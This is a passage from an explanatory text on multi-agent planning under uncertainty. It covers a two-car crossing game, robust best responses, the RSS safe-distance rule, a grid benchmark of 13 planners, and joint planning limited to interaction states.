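| Watch for one step, then go if B waited | 9 | 9 | −90 |
| Go with probability 0.059 per step | 3.9 | 2.5 | 3.5 |
| Go with probability 0.051 per step | 3.5 | 3.5 | 3.5 |

If B is a driver who would have let A pass, A gives up about two thirds of its reward for the guarantee. The guarantee also holds only on average, and A still crashes in 5 per cent of games if B goes at once.

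Johanson, Zinkevich and Bowling proposed a compromise in 2007 in which the planner assumes that the opponent follows a given model with probability $m$ and otherwise does whatever is worst for the planner. The resulting policy is the best response to the model at $m = 1$ and the worst-case policy at $m = 0$.

Applied to the crossing with "B waits" as the model, and only to policies with a constant $p$, the compromise maximises

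$$m \cdot \frac{10p}{0.1 + 0.9p} + (1-m)(9 - 109p)$$

for $p$ of at least 0.051. Up to a confidence of about 70 per cent, A should keep to the worst-case policy. At 80 per cent, the best $p$ is about 0.10, which yields 5.3 points if the model is right and −2.1 in the worst case. At 90 per cent, it is about 0.21, for 7.2 or −13.7 points. Going at once is best only above 99 per cent. The planner still has to choose $m$, and a long record of B waiting in other traffic may justify less confidence than it seems to.

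Another way to soften the worst case is to exclude behaviour that no reasonable driver shows. Responsibility-sensitive safety (RSS), which researchers at the company Mobileye proposed in 2017, does this with fixed limits on how hard cars brake and accelerate. Its best-known rule gives the distance a car should keep from the one in front.

The rule assumes that the front car, driving at speed $v_f$, suddenly brakes as hard as the limit $B$ allows. It then travels another $v_f^2/(2B)$ before it stops. The rear car, at speed $v_r$, needs a time $\rho$ to respond, and in the meantime it may even accelerate at up to $a$. After that it brakes at a rate of at least $b$. For the cars not to touch, the gap has to be at least

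$$d_{\min} = \max\left(0,\; v_r\rho + \tfrac12 a\rho^2 + \frac{(v_r + a\rho)^2}{2b} - \frac{v_f^2}{2B}\right)$$

For example, suppose both cars are travelling at 20 metres per second (72 km/h), with a response time of half a second, $a = 2$, $b = 4$ and $B = 8$ metres per second squared. The rear car travels 10.25 metres before it brakes and 55.1 metres while braking, and the front car needs 25 metres to stop. The gap must therefore be about 40 metres. If the front car could stop instantly, the gap would have to be about 65 metres.

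The guarantee depends on the limits. If the front car runs into a stationary lorry, it stops faster than $B$ allows, and 40 metres may be too little. Stricter limits cover more such cases but lead to larger gaps, which other drivers may fill. The formula also doesn't determine who goes first at a crossing, so the cars still need a priority rule.

### A test with up to 50 agents

Zhu and Lin compared 13 planners on grids where every agent has to reach its own goal and the planner doesn't know the others' goals. Most of the planners start by assuming that each opponent is equally likely to be heading for any empty cell, and revise this as they watch. Two are much simpler. The "safe agent" rules out any move that could lead to a collision in the next step, whatever the others do, and takes the best remaining move towards its goal. It can get stuck forever behind an agent that has stopped, so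 the "enhanced safe agent" treats a neighbour that has stood still for long enough as an obstacle and goes around it.

Each score is the average number of steps to the goal, so lower is better. A run with a collision counts as the maximum time allowed, 48 steps with four agents and 256 with fifty. "Mixed" opponents mostly head for their own goals, and "chasing" opponents sometimes steer towards the tested agent.

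| Planner | 4 agents: mixed | chasing | same planner | 50 agents: mixed | chasing | same planner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores the others | 13.4 | 20.9 | 27.4 | 182 | 194 | 256 |
| Safe agent | 13.5 | 11.4 | 27.5 | 112 | 79 | 77 |
| Enhanced safe agent | 8.4 | 11.8 | 11.6 | 75 | 80 | 209 |
| Follows an equilibrium for the likely goals | 11.5 | 19.7 | 19.1 | 163 | 188 | – |
| Searches all moves ahead | 8.3 | 13.7 | 9.6 | – | – | – |
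| Searches a sample of moves ahead | 11.7 | 18.5 | 14.0 | 119 | 133 | – |

The planner that ignores the other agents plans its route as if the grid were empty. When all fifty agents did this, every run scored the maximum of 256. With few agents, careful search was the best planner shown here, both against mixed opponents and against copies of itself. With twenty or more, searching all moves was infeasible, and the sampled version did worse than the enhanced safe agent. The planners that followed an equilibrium were never the best. Zhu and Lin take this as support for their view that an equilibrium offers little help against unknown opponents.

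The safe agents did especially well against the chasing opponents. These opponents don't behave like any of the assumed types, so careful inference about their goals leads to wrong predictions, which the safe agents don't make. However, a safe agent guards against risk only in its next move, so it can still enter a place from which every following move is risky.

The last column shows that the enhanced version did far better against its own kind than the plain version among four agents, but far worse among fifty. This is probably because the enhancement restores the assumption that a stationary neighbour will stay put. In a crowd of agents that all pause for each other, many stationary neighbours are only waiting, and start to move when the agent tries to go around them.

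The scores varied widely between runs, and a crash counted as no worse than failing to arrive in time. On a real road, a crash is much worse, so the scores probably understate the advantage of caution.

### Planning jointly only where agents meet

At any given moment, most robots in a warehouse are too far apart to affect each other. In *Interaction-Driven Markov Games for Decentralized Multiagent Planning under Uncertainty*, Spaan and Melo (2008) use this to limit joint planning to a few *interaction states*. In the other states, each robot plans with its own MDP, which leaves out the other robots.

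Their example has two robots in an H-shaped building with 21 cells, where a single doorway connects the two sides. Each robot has a goal on the far side. The robots may damage each other if they enter the doorway together, so the designer marks the joint positions in which both are close to it. In those positions, they exchange all the information they need and choose a joint action, and they share a penalty if they meet in the doorway. Everywhere else, they act independently without communicating.

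Planning jointly only in the interaction states can greatly reduce the number of joint positions to consider. The ten robots on 100 cells have $10^{20}$ joint positions. If they can collide only in the nine cells around one doorway, and never more than two robots are there at once, joint planning has to cover 81 positions for a pair. With three robots at the doorway it would have to cover 729. In a dense crowd almost every state would be an interaction state, so the model would be almost the same as the full game.

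The designer has to identify the interaction states correctly, because in any state left out, the robots plan as if they were alone. The interaction states also affect plans outside them. A robot choosing between the doorway and a longer corridor has to know how long it will probably wait at the doorway, which depends on the joint plan there. Spaan and Melo acknowledge that the individual and interaction parts of a robot's value are only apparently separate, because both depend on what all the robots do. Their solution method is therefore approximate.

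Within the region, they assume that communication is free and perfect and that the agents share an interest in avoiding the penalty. If two cars from different companies couldn't exchange messages, they would face the whole crossing game again when they reached the region.

### Choosing a method

If agents interact rarely and only in known places, joint planning in those places takes little extra computation and leaves the rest of the plan unchanged. In dense traffic, they may interact everywhere, and the planner then has to account for the other agents throughout, usually with a cruder model.

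The worse a mistake would be, the more evidence the planner needs before it relies on a forecast. At the crossing, where the penalty for a crash is 100 points, A should watch for one step unless it is more than 99 per cent sure that B will wait. If two cars that went together only blocked each other and scored nothing, 90 per cent would be enough. When a mistake can't be undone, a check like the safe agent's is useful even for a planner with a detailed model of the others. The planner can use its model to choose among the moves that pass the check, so a wrong forecast wastes time more often than it causes a crash.

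Imposing a rule, where possible, usually achieves more than improving the agents' reasoning. A right-of-way rule gives the two cars a combined 19 points, compared with about 7 at best when both go with the same probability. Without such a rule, the planner should account for the possibility that other agents reason as it does, because several of the methods work well against simple opponents but fail against copies of themselves.

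Computing power limits the remaining options. For a problem with three agents and about a million states, Zhu and Lin recommend searching every combination of moves two steps ahead and using an equilibrium to estimate what follows. For very large problems, where even those estimates require too much computation, they see simple rules like the safe agent's as the only choice.
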